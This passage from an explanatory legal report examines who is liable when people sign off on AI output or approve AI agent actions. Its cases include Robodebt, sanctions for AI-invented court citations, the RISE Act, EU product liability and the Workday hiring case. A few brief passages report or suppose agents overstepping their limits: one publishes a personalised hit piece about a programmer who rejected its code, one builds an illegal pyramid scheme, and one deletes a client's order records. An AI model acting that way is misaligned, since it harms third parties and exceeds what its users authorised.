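The remedies also differ. A family that receives a demand for repayment can ask a court to cancel it. A victim attacked after being given a low score would need compensation, because cancelling the score would not help her. She would have to show that a careful officer would have raised the score and that the extra protection would probably have prevented the attack. An officer who leaves a low score unchanged is therefore less likely to face a successful claim than one who approves a repayment demand, even though the harm may be far worse.

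### Robodebt, where nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checking from welfare debt assessments. It estimated recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment when the estimate did not match what they had reported. Averaging misstates the fortnightly earnings of anyone with irregular work. Someone who earns A$26,000 in six months and then claims benefits while unemployed appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing.

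The programme was unlawful. It pursued thousands of people for debts that many did not owe, and reports have linked it to several suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The debts did not carry a caseworker's name, so investigators looked at the people who had developed and defended the programme. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023.

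The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on Robodebt on 11 March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney, names the two as Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell, both former senior officials. Wilson intentionally misled the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015.

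The commission did not refer either of them for criminal prosecution. It cleared Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, according to Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* (2026). One woman, who had lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing".

The two officials' misconduct was deceiving other parts of government. An official who honestly approved an inaccurate system would not have committed that misconduct, however many people the system harmed. Removing the reviewers directed attention to senior officials, which rarely happens when a junior employee has signed each decision, but it also removed the people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

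### When checking means doing the work again

The systems in these cases each did one job, such as matching faces or flagging fraud. Relins and Birks argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (July 2026) that human review makes even less sense for general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that attempt almost any task described to them. Their paper is about British policing, where forces are considering such systems for drafting reports and summarising intelligence.

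A narrow tool gives a score with a known error rate. The reviewer can use information the tool lacks to judge whether the score makes sense in context, without redoing the calculation. A general-purpose system instead writes the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, she must either already know the right answer, in which case she didn't need the system, or repeat the work herself. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful review.

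Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to read 300 pages of witness statements. An AI system summarises them in 40 sentences, each with a page reference, and she needs three minutes to check each one. After two hours she knows whether everything in the summary is accurate, but she would have to read all 300 pages to find out whether it omits an alibi on page 212.

The example also shows where their argument is too strong. Two hours of checking would catch invented facts and misquotations and still save eight hours. Review is close to useless only against omissions and misleading emphasis. Those matter a great deal in a criminal investigation, where one missing fact could clear a suspect, but less in a summary of routine correspondence. Relins and Birks would reply that a document's importance can change later, as when a supervisor uses a routine incident summary to decide whether a child needs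 protection.

Detroit's experience complicates the contrast between narrow and general systems, because it shows that people may not check a system's output even when they can. Facial recognition is a narrow tool, and the context that would have cleared Woodruff was easy to obtain. Her lawyers said the detective could have learned that she was pregnant by driving 15 minutes to her house.

General-purpose AI could also give officers an incentive under American law not to read the evidence. The detective won partly because she did not know of evidence that cleared Woodruff. An officer who reads only an AI summary of the statements will know of less such evidence than one who reads everything, and so may be safer from a lawsuit. Courts could prevent this by treating a failure to read the file as reckless, at least when the officer knew the summary might be incomplete.

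Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers can measure how it behaves in specific police tasks, and to use narrower tools instead where those are sufficient. Forces would lose the benefits of general-purpose AI during a pause, and Relins and Birks do not estimate how large those benefits are.

### A named person to appeal to

If officials can't check an algorithm properly and rarely face consequences for its mistakes, a government could remove their names and accept responsibility as an institution. The main argument against this is that a citizen needs to be able to reach somebody who can hear her explanation and change the decision. Michigan's claimants had a right to several levels of appeal, but this was little use to people who did not know they had been accused and could not get anyone to answer the phone.

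An official can be answerable for a decision without being personally liable for damages. She has to give reasons, consider new evidence and correct mistakes, while the agency pays for any harm. She may be more willing to admit an error if doing so will not cost her money.

But an agency creates a moral crumple zone if it prints the caseworker's name on every letter and lets only the software reverse a decision. The letter should instead name someone who can change the decision. In Woodruff's case, the detective could be found and knew the truth within minutes, but only a prosecutor she could not reach that day had the power to withdraw the charge.

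## Is a person liable for AI work they sign or agent actions they approve?

The Detroit detective who recognised the mistake in Woodruff's case had no power to cancel the warrant, but a lawyer who signs a court filing can check it, rewrite it or decide not to send it. Courts hold the lawyer personally responsible for its contents even if an AI tool wrote it. The law is much less settled for people who give final approval by clicking a button before an AI agent sends an email, buys something or changes a program.

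### What a lawyer's signature means

In American federal courts, anyone who files a document certifies under Rule 11 that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a false citation can still break the rule.

The best-known AI case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz researched the law with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role". He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's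 fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. The lawyers had made matters worse by defending the research after others questioned it.

English courts enforce a similar duty mainly through professional regulators. *The insider* (Regan, 2025) describes a barrister who cited five fake cases in a claim against a London council. She argued that the legal principles were sound and only the citations were wrong. The High Court judges in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) thought this missed the point, because she could have searched for the cases on a free public website. The hearing had focused on whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), but the judges referred the lawyers to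 their regulators instead.

### Signing for a colleague

Many of these filings passed through several lawyers. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an associate filed a letter that cited one non-existent case and misdescribed a real one. Lenden Webb, who owned the firm and supervised her, was named in the signature block but had never read the letter. He told the court he had not thought its demand for an explanation was directed at him, because he had not researched or drafted the letter.

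Judge Peter Kang ordered Webb to pay a $1,001 fine without reimbursement from the firm and to take at least four hours of training. Rule 11 exempts disputes over the exchange of evidence, so the judge relied on local rules and the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. Fines mainly for failing to supervise appear to be rare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

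The associate had used CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers. Webb had read the maker's disclaimer about accuracy, but he said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent cases, an assurance that did not excuse him. The developer paid nothing because these rules apply to the people who appear before the court, not to their suppliers. To recover its losses, a firm would have to sue the developer separately, and the disclaimer would count against the firm.

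British immigration judges have been stricter about supervisors in principle. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a solicitor had filed his brother's draft without checking it, and four of its citations were wrong. The judges thought it made no difference whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors. They thought a supervisor who misses a junior's fake citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior learn. They referred the solicitor to his regulator.

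American penalties do not always follow that ranking. The table adds four cases from Judge Kang's order, LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*, and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* and *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

| Case | What the lawyer did | Result for that lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, 2025 | Two lawyers signed a motion without reading it | Fined $1,000 each, while the drafter paid $3,000 |
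| *Johnson v. Dunn*, 2025 | A partner did not check his team's citations | Public reprimand, removal from the case and a report to the state bar |
| Lexos patent case | Two signed without reading; a third read the filing but did not check its citations | All three sanctioned, along with a colleague who helped draft it |
| *Hill v. Workday*, 2026 | The firm's owner did not read his associate's letter | $1,001 and training |
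| Delaware case, November 2026 | Local counsel received the brief at the last minute | Found to have broken conduct rules but not fined |

The Delaware lawyer took responsibility for the errors anyway. The outcome suggests that when a court sets the penalty, it may consider how much time the signer had, even if a lack of time does not excuse the signature.

A firm's policies can also affect who pays. Judge Kang cited an Oklahoma decision, *Mattox*, which held that having no AI policy counts against a firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed false quotations. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise his firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. But a New York appeal court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York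 Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). If courts generally spare firms that have a written policy, firms will have a reason to write one whether or not it improves checking.

### Why the rule is simple

Lawyers had to check their citations long before ChatGPT. In 1988 an American appeals court upheld sanctions against a party that had, among other things, cited "nonexistent rules of law". Judges therefore did not need a new theory of AI liability to sanction lawyers for false citations produced by AI. They also do not have to wait for an injured person to sue, because they can discover the problem by looking up the citation.

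A signer can quickly check whether a cited case exists. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes two minutes to find, the check takes 40 minutes. The answer is nearly always yes or no, and the signer doesn't need to understand how the AI works to get it. The caseworker in the benefits example had no comparable check, because the software never showed her the medical report.

Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer. At 15 minutes a case, the same brief would take five hours. In Brinsa's example, the cited cases were real, but the lawyer had described them inaccurately. When someone pointed out that his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

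The Upper Tribunal's amended claim form now requires a legal representative to confirm that each authority exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the point it is cited for. A representative who signs this statement when a citation is false should ordinarily expect to be referred to the regulator. The new form makes the duty to check harder to overlook, but it does not give the signer more time to do the checking.

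### Have penalties reduced the errors?

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps the main public database of these cases. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

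The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five.

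Some penalties are much heavier. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). Case-ending sanctions also hurt the client, who may not have known how the lawyer did the research.

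Early penalties did not stop lawyers from filing fake citations. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, the year of *Mata*, then 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fake citations in the second half of 2025, after *Ayinde* had received wide publicity. More lawyers were using AI in those years, so errors could have risen even if each lawyer was checking more carefully, and nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted.

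Charlotin's worldwide case counts have recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, he had found only 117 for the fourth quarter. He credits the fall mostly to better AI tools, not sanctions. Part of it may also reflect a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 leaves 944 from earlier years. His database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More than 200 older cases therefore seem to have been found later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

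Fines of this size give lawyers little reason to check. If an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is $30, less than many American lawyers charge for ten minutes' work. Publicity, lost clients and the threat to a lawyer's licence probably matter more. Courts also punish dishonesty about the mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

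Better tools may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. The British judges found that Google's AI search named judges who had supposedly decided a non-existent asylum case, and gave different names when the question was rephrased. All the judges it named had plausibly been sitting in that court at the time. A senior British prosecutor also cited an invented case to the High Court. The case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report of November 2026 quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

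### Whose act is an approved purchase?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a user is liable for harm from an AI agent's action that the user approved, so lawyers have to reason from older rules on contracts, negligence and agency.

Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to order 20 cases of paper cups. The agent enters 200 on a supplier's website and asks her to approve the purchase, and she clicks "approve". The first question is whether the order legally counts as hers.

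Under agency law, a person who appoints an agent to act on her behalf is bound by contracts the agent makes within the authority she gave, or the authority she led the other side to believe the agent had. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares an AI user to such a person, with the user's prompt setting out the AI agent's goals and limits. One difference he notes is that the developer also limits what the AI agent can do.

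The comparison is imperfect because a program cannot be sued for exceeding its authority, as a human agent can. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, the café owner placed the order herself, much as if she had faxed it.

American legislation on electronic contracts reaches a similar result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, provided that the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without an individual's review. An order that the owner reviewed may therefore be her own act rather than the agent's, though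 she would probably be bound either way.

The state act lets an individual cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 200 instead of 20 on a website with no confirmation page.

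It fits the café owner's case badly because her own agent made the error, not the supplier's. The supplier's website may also have shown a confirmation page, though only her agent would have seen it. She could still rely on the general law of mistake, which would help her most if the supplier should have realised that the order was wrong, for instance because she had never bought more than 20 cases before.

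### When the approved action hurts someone else

If an agent injures an outsider or destroys someone's property, the person harmed normally has to show that the user was negligent. A contract rule that attributes the order to the café owner does not make her negligent.

Suppose a freelance web designer asks an agent to clear temporary files from a client's server. The agent asks permission to run a clean-up script, she approves, and the script deletes the client's order records. A court would want to know what the permission prompt showed her. If it listed the order records among the files to delete, her approval looks careless. If it gave only the script's name, her approval is weak evidence of what she accepted.

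The court would also compare the harm with what she approved. She agreed only to delete temporary files, so she can argue that the agent exceeded her permission when it deleted business records. This argument is weaker if she had given the agent unrestricted access to the server, because that access made the larger loss possible.

Whether a reasonable user would have noticed the danger depends partly on the user's expertise. A court would expect a professional designer to know more about scripts than a café owner. Approving a request can be careless even though users approve more than nine in ten of the requests that coding agents make. The designer's clearest mistake may have been failing to back up the records before approving the action, if a competent designer would have done so.

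Some approvals resemble a lawyer's signature. If an agent shows the user a two-paragraph email and its recipients, she can read it in less than a minute and understand what sending it will do. Krook recounts how an agent wrote and published "a personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. A user who read and approved an article like that would struggle to deny responsibility for publishing it. She would have a better defence if she had never seen it, though a court could still ask why she had let the agent publish without asking her first.

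A developer's terms of service can make the user responsible for an agent's actions or require her to cover the developer's losses. Such terms may decide a dispute between the user and the developer, subject to consumer protection law. The client whose records disappeared never agreed to the terms, so they do not bind the client, who can still try to sue the developer.

### Can ordinary negligence law cope?

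In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents call for targeted changes to the law on compensation for harm, not a new system. His argument covers agents that work under some human supervision. Many scholars think unpredictable software makes it too hard to prove what caused an injury. Herbosch replies that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have cured the patient.

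Some American states deal with that uncertainty by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. The same approach could apply to a careless approval. Suppose the web designer did not read the prompt, but careful designers would have spotted the danger only 40% of the time. Under the usual test, the client recovers nothing from her for the careless approval, because the client cannot show that care would probably have prevented the $50,000 loss. A court that compensated lost chances could award 40% of the loss, or $20,000.

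Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which an American claimant does not have to propose a safer design. This would strengthen the client's claim against the developer when bad data caused the agent's error. The client would still have to prove that the data caused the error, which could be difficult without access to the developer's records.

Herbosch's argument shows that courts can decide these cases using familiar methods, but not that the results will be satisfactory. A court could find that the designer behaved reasonably, that the developer's product was not defective and that the client must bear the loss. Herbosch accepts that complex systems create difficulties. He also warns that heavy liability could discourage the use of agents that largely benefit people other than those who would pay for the harm.

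### When approval could be a crime

Krook writes mainly about criminal liability. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people online to do the physical work. He concludes that the user is not criminally liable, because she did not intend a crime. A user who tells the agent to commit a crime is liable even if the agent or other people carry it out.

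His example does not include an approval screen, and adding one could change the result. If the agent had told the user that it was about to pay early investors with later investors' money and she clicked "approve", prosecutors could use the record to show that she knew about the fraud. If it had asked only for permission to "set up payments", the click would prove very little about what she knew.

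An agent may also commit a more serious crime than the user wanted. Krook, relying on an older British case about accomplices, suggests that the user could be liable if she foresaw that the more serious crime might happen. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Under the current English rule, foresight is evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the crime but is not enough by itself.

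Krook examines five scenarios with four possible defendants in each, for a total of 20 outcomes. He finds that the defendant is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten depending on facts such as knowledge or negligence, and is not liable in nine. Five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be prosecuted in any of the scenarios, so the figure of nine overstates the gap in the law.

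To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users when an agent creates a risk that is common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for some harms to the public. Strict liability for commonly known risks is harder to justify than the bypassing offence, which targets a deliberate choice, because it could convict someone who read the approval prompt carefully and had no way to see what the agent was about to do.

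## Does a human sign-off protect the developer from liability?

A reviewer's careless approval does not automatically clear the developer, because a court can hold both liable for the same harm. The developer pays less only if a legal rule limits its liability because of the reviewer's involvement. American law has several such rules, and a bill in Congress would add a much stronger one. In the European Union, a reviewer's mistake does much less to reduce the developer's liability when a defective product has physically injured someone.

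### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Manufacturers normally have a duty to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned intermediary rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets that duty by warning the doctor. The doctor, unlike the company, knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks. A federal appeals court gave the rule its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that damaged a patient's sight. The manufacturer lost because it had not warned doctors adequately.

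The warning has to contain what the doctor needs to know. Suppose a developer knows that its program misses one in ten brain bleeds in patients over 80, but tells hospitals only that "results may vary". If an elderly patient sued, the developer could not rely on the rule. If it had disclosed the figure, the patient would have a weaker claim against the developer and might have to prove that the doctor was careless. The rule covers only claims about warnings, so a patient can still argue that the software was badly designed.

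The rule suits medical AI less well than drugs. A doctor can watch for a listed side effect, but a program's errors may follow no pattern she can recognise. The hospital usually chooses the software, and a warning sent to its purchasing department may never reach her. The rule fits especially badly where her review is nominal. In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, the named prescriber may have no contact with the patient, and would then lack the personal knowledge that justifies warning her instead of the patient.

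### Contracts that pass the cost on

Developers can also protect themselves through their contracts with customers. According to Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the usual terms limit what the developer owes, make the customer cover the developer's losses (an indemnity) or disclaim guarantees of quality that the law would otherwise imply. Tschider adds that companies now use such terms to make consumers supervise AI they cannot understand.

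In the benefits example, the injured woman recovered $90,000, of which the developer owed $40,000 and the administrator $50,000. An administrator that had agreed to indemnify the developer would end up paying the whole $90,000. A cap on the developer's liability to the administrator could also shift part of the developer's share. Suppose the woman collects all $90,000 from the administrator under joint and several liability, and the contract lets the administrator recover no more than $15,000 from the developer. The administrator would then bear $75,000, although the court assigned it and its caseworker only $50,000.

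The woman receives the same amount in each case, because she never agreed to the contract. The developer could also bear some or all of the loss if its customer goes bankrupt and can't pay the full indemnity.

A contract might instead require a qualified person to review every output. Under that clause, the caseworker's hasty review would put the administrator in breach of contract. The administrator's best reply would be that the developer knew how many files each caseworker handled and sold the software as a way to handle them.

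### Medical software that a doctor can check

American regulators regulate some medical software less strictly because a doctor can check it. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a 2016 law excluded certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software. The program also must not analyse medical images, so the knee-scan program described earlier would not qualify.

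According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label tell the professional what the software is for, which patients it is meant for and what information it needs. It should also explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm.

Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define that term. The change could weaken review in practice, because a doctor can accept a single recommendation with less thought than she needs to choose between several.

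The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review condition, though the FDA has not said which decisions are time-critical. It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

The condition concerns the developer's intent, so a program could meet it by displaying a clear explanation, even if busy doctors never open it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which it does not.

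The exemption spares a developer the cost of regulation but doesn't make it immune from lawsuits. It can even remove a defence, because exempt software never goes through the FDA's most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed that review. But most FDA-authorised medical AI went through a lighter process that gives much less protection, so few developers lose a valuable defence by being exempt. An exempt developer can also tell a jury that it designed its product for doctors to check.

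### The RISE Act's offer of immunity

On 12 June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act. Section 4 of the bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Such a professional holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. Doctors, lawyers and engineers could qualify, but the benefits caseworker, a driver supervising a car and most people who approve an AI agent's actions would not.

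The developer would have to disclose a good deal in return:

- a public model card, describing the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed and what its limitations are
- a public model specification, containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers
- clear documentation for professionals of its known limitations, the ways it fails and its appropriate uses

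The developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill defines an "error" to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and failing to guard against foreseeable harm is what usually makes a company negligent. The immunity would override state law, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside a professional's use of the product.

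A developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. Suppose it discovers on 1 March that its program confuses two drugs. A patient harmed on 20 March probably could not sue the developer unless the delay was reckless, even if the developer could have warned doctors on the day it discovered the problem. If the developer missed the 31 March deadline, a patient harmed in April could sue, but only if the missing update caused the injury.

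In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator argues that professionals should verify AI output and stand behind their advice. Her office says that differing state rules create uncertainty and discourage investment. She denies that her bill gives AI blanket immunity, on the grounds that developers must disclose how their products work. That disclosure would be valuable because doctors and lawyers often know little about the instructions behind the tools they use, and injured people's lawyers could also read the disclosures.

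The bargain depends on informed professionals catching the errors, which they often fail to do even after training. Section 4 does not require that the professional had time to check. A patient could argue that the immunity should not apply to a doctor who approves everything, because that doctor is not exercising independent judgement, but the bill doesn't make clear whether this argument would succeed.

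The immunity could also leave patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a program's error injures ten patients, and courts find that four of their doctors were careless. The other six patients can recover only from the developer, and the bill would end their claims unless an exception applied. Some of the six might have failed to prove a case against the developer anyway. Mock jurors tend to see following AI advice as reasonable, so many injured patients could be unable to recover from their doctors.

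The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Lummis introduced it. The proposed start date of 1 December 2025 has passed, and the bill will lapse unless the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, passes it.

### European product liability

Under Article 13 of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced even if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A human reviewer usually counts as a third party.

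Suppose the woman in the benefits example lives in the EU and has €60,000 in medical costs and lost wages. In an American state with several liability, a developer with 40% of the fault would owe €24,000. Under the directive, it owes all €60,000 if a defect in its software helped cause her illness. The developer may then seek a contribution from the administrator under national law. The caseworker's approval can still affect which company finally pays, but the developer, not the woman, bears the risk that the administrator can't pay its share. The EU's 1985 directive already contained this rule of full liability.

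The woman must still show that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use. The developer could argue that its software is safe if someone reviews its results as instructed, and she could answer that hasty review was foreseeable. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply.

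A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties on human oversight take effect, a claimant could argue that they are such rules. If a developer's screen hides the medical report, the failed review might then count as evidence against the developer. The developer would have a right to rebut the presumption.

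A sign-off can still help the developer when the reviewer is also the victim. Article 13 lets a court reduce or reject a claim because of the injured person's fault, which could include a driver ignoring the road or a user approving an obviously dangerous action. Developers cannot get the same protection from their terms of service, because Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting what they owe an injured person.

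The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it would not cover benefit software that the developer first sold in 2025. Its preamble also excludes claims based only on financial loss, a privacy violation or discrimination. The woman could still claim the wages she lost while ill, because that loss results from her illness. The directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so a business would have to rely on other law if an AI agent deleted its order records.

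The preamble also distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong medical answer is only information, like a mistake in an e-book. The patient would reply that the software that produced the answer was defective. Courts will have to decide how far this distinction protects AI developers.

### Google's argument that users can check

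Google tried a different defence in Munich, arguing that users could check its AI's answers for themselves. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries shown above Google's search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, the summary described the company as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The source it listed first did not mention them.

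Google argued that readers could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The LG München I (2026), a regional court, answered on 28 May 2026 that being able to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. The judges compared the AI summary to a newspaper headline, because it made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to look further. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

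That last point applies to many AI products sold as a way to save time. But the people searching owed the publishers no duty to check anything, whereas a doctor or caseworker does have such a duty. The Munich judges did not consider what happens when someone paid to review the output fails to do so.

The ruling has other limits too. It was an interim order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court awarded no damages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that the judges did not decide whether Google had to check summaries before anyone complained, because the publishers had already notified it. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

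Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that, days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims against a search company, reasoning that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites. The two rulings do not directly conflict because they addressed different claims.

A user's check helped the developer in the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the product warned users about errors and the journalist had found the claim to be false. Both mattered because defamation law is concerned with what others come to believe about a person. They would have been less relevant if the journalist had published the accusation.

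The security writer Bruce Schneier supports the Munich approach. He argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company should answer for its AI's statements as it would for a human employee's. Otherwise, he says, companies could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper AI and also avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

### When the developer acts for the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's applicant-screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that American laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that the companies made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it.

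In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software disadvantaged protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it to. He alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". The reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

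Workday relied on an earlier ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. Judge Lin found that the ruling did not apply to Workday. Chang explains that it was meant to protect employees with limited resources, which is not a concern for a large software company. In May 2025, Lin allowed older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The company still had to defend the lawsuit in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether its software discriminated.

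Meaningful review by employers could help Workday. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says the agency ruling relied heavily on how much authority the software had. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* adds that the court emphasised the alleged lack of meaningful human oversight. If recruiters read the applications and often disagreed with the software, Workday could argue more convincingly that it supplied only a tool. Chang would likewise treat a company as a tool provider if it supplies a database but doesn't score anyone.

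Nominal review could make Workday's position worse. An agent must be under the control of the business it acts for, and a software company might deny being one because employers can't inspect or direct its algorithm. Chang answers that employers keep control because they can override results, switch off features, audit the output or end the contract, even if they never do. On this view, if recruiters can override the software but always accept its rejections, the employer has enough control to make Workday its agent, and the software in effect decides who is rejected. This is a scholar's argument about a case at an early stage, and higher courts may disagree.

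### Moving liability outside the loop

Tschider argues that a human reviewer can act as a "liability shield", because the developer can blame human error and nobody properly examines the unsafe product. She says reviewers usually don't know the range of decisions an AI can make or the ways it can malfunction, and they cannot inspect a system that its developer keeps secret. She also argues that companies come to depend on the reviewer for safety when they should be improving the product. She wants legislators to move liability from reviewers to the people who choose the system's data and who design, train and test it.

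Her proposal would give the people outside the loop legal duties covering design, testing, governance and continuing review. It would also create a private right to sue.
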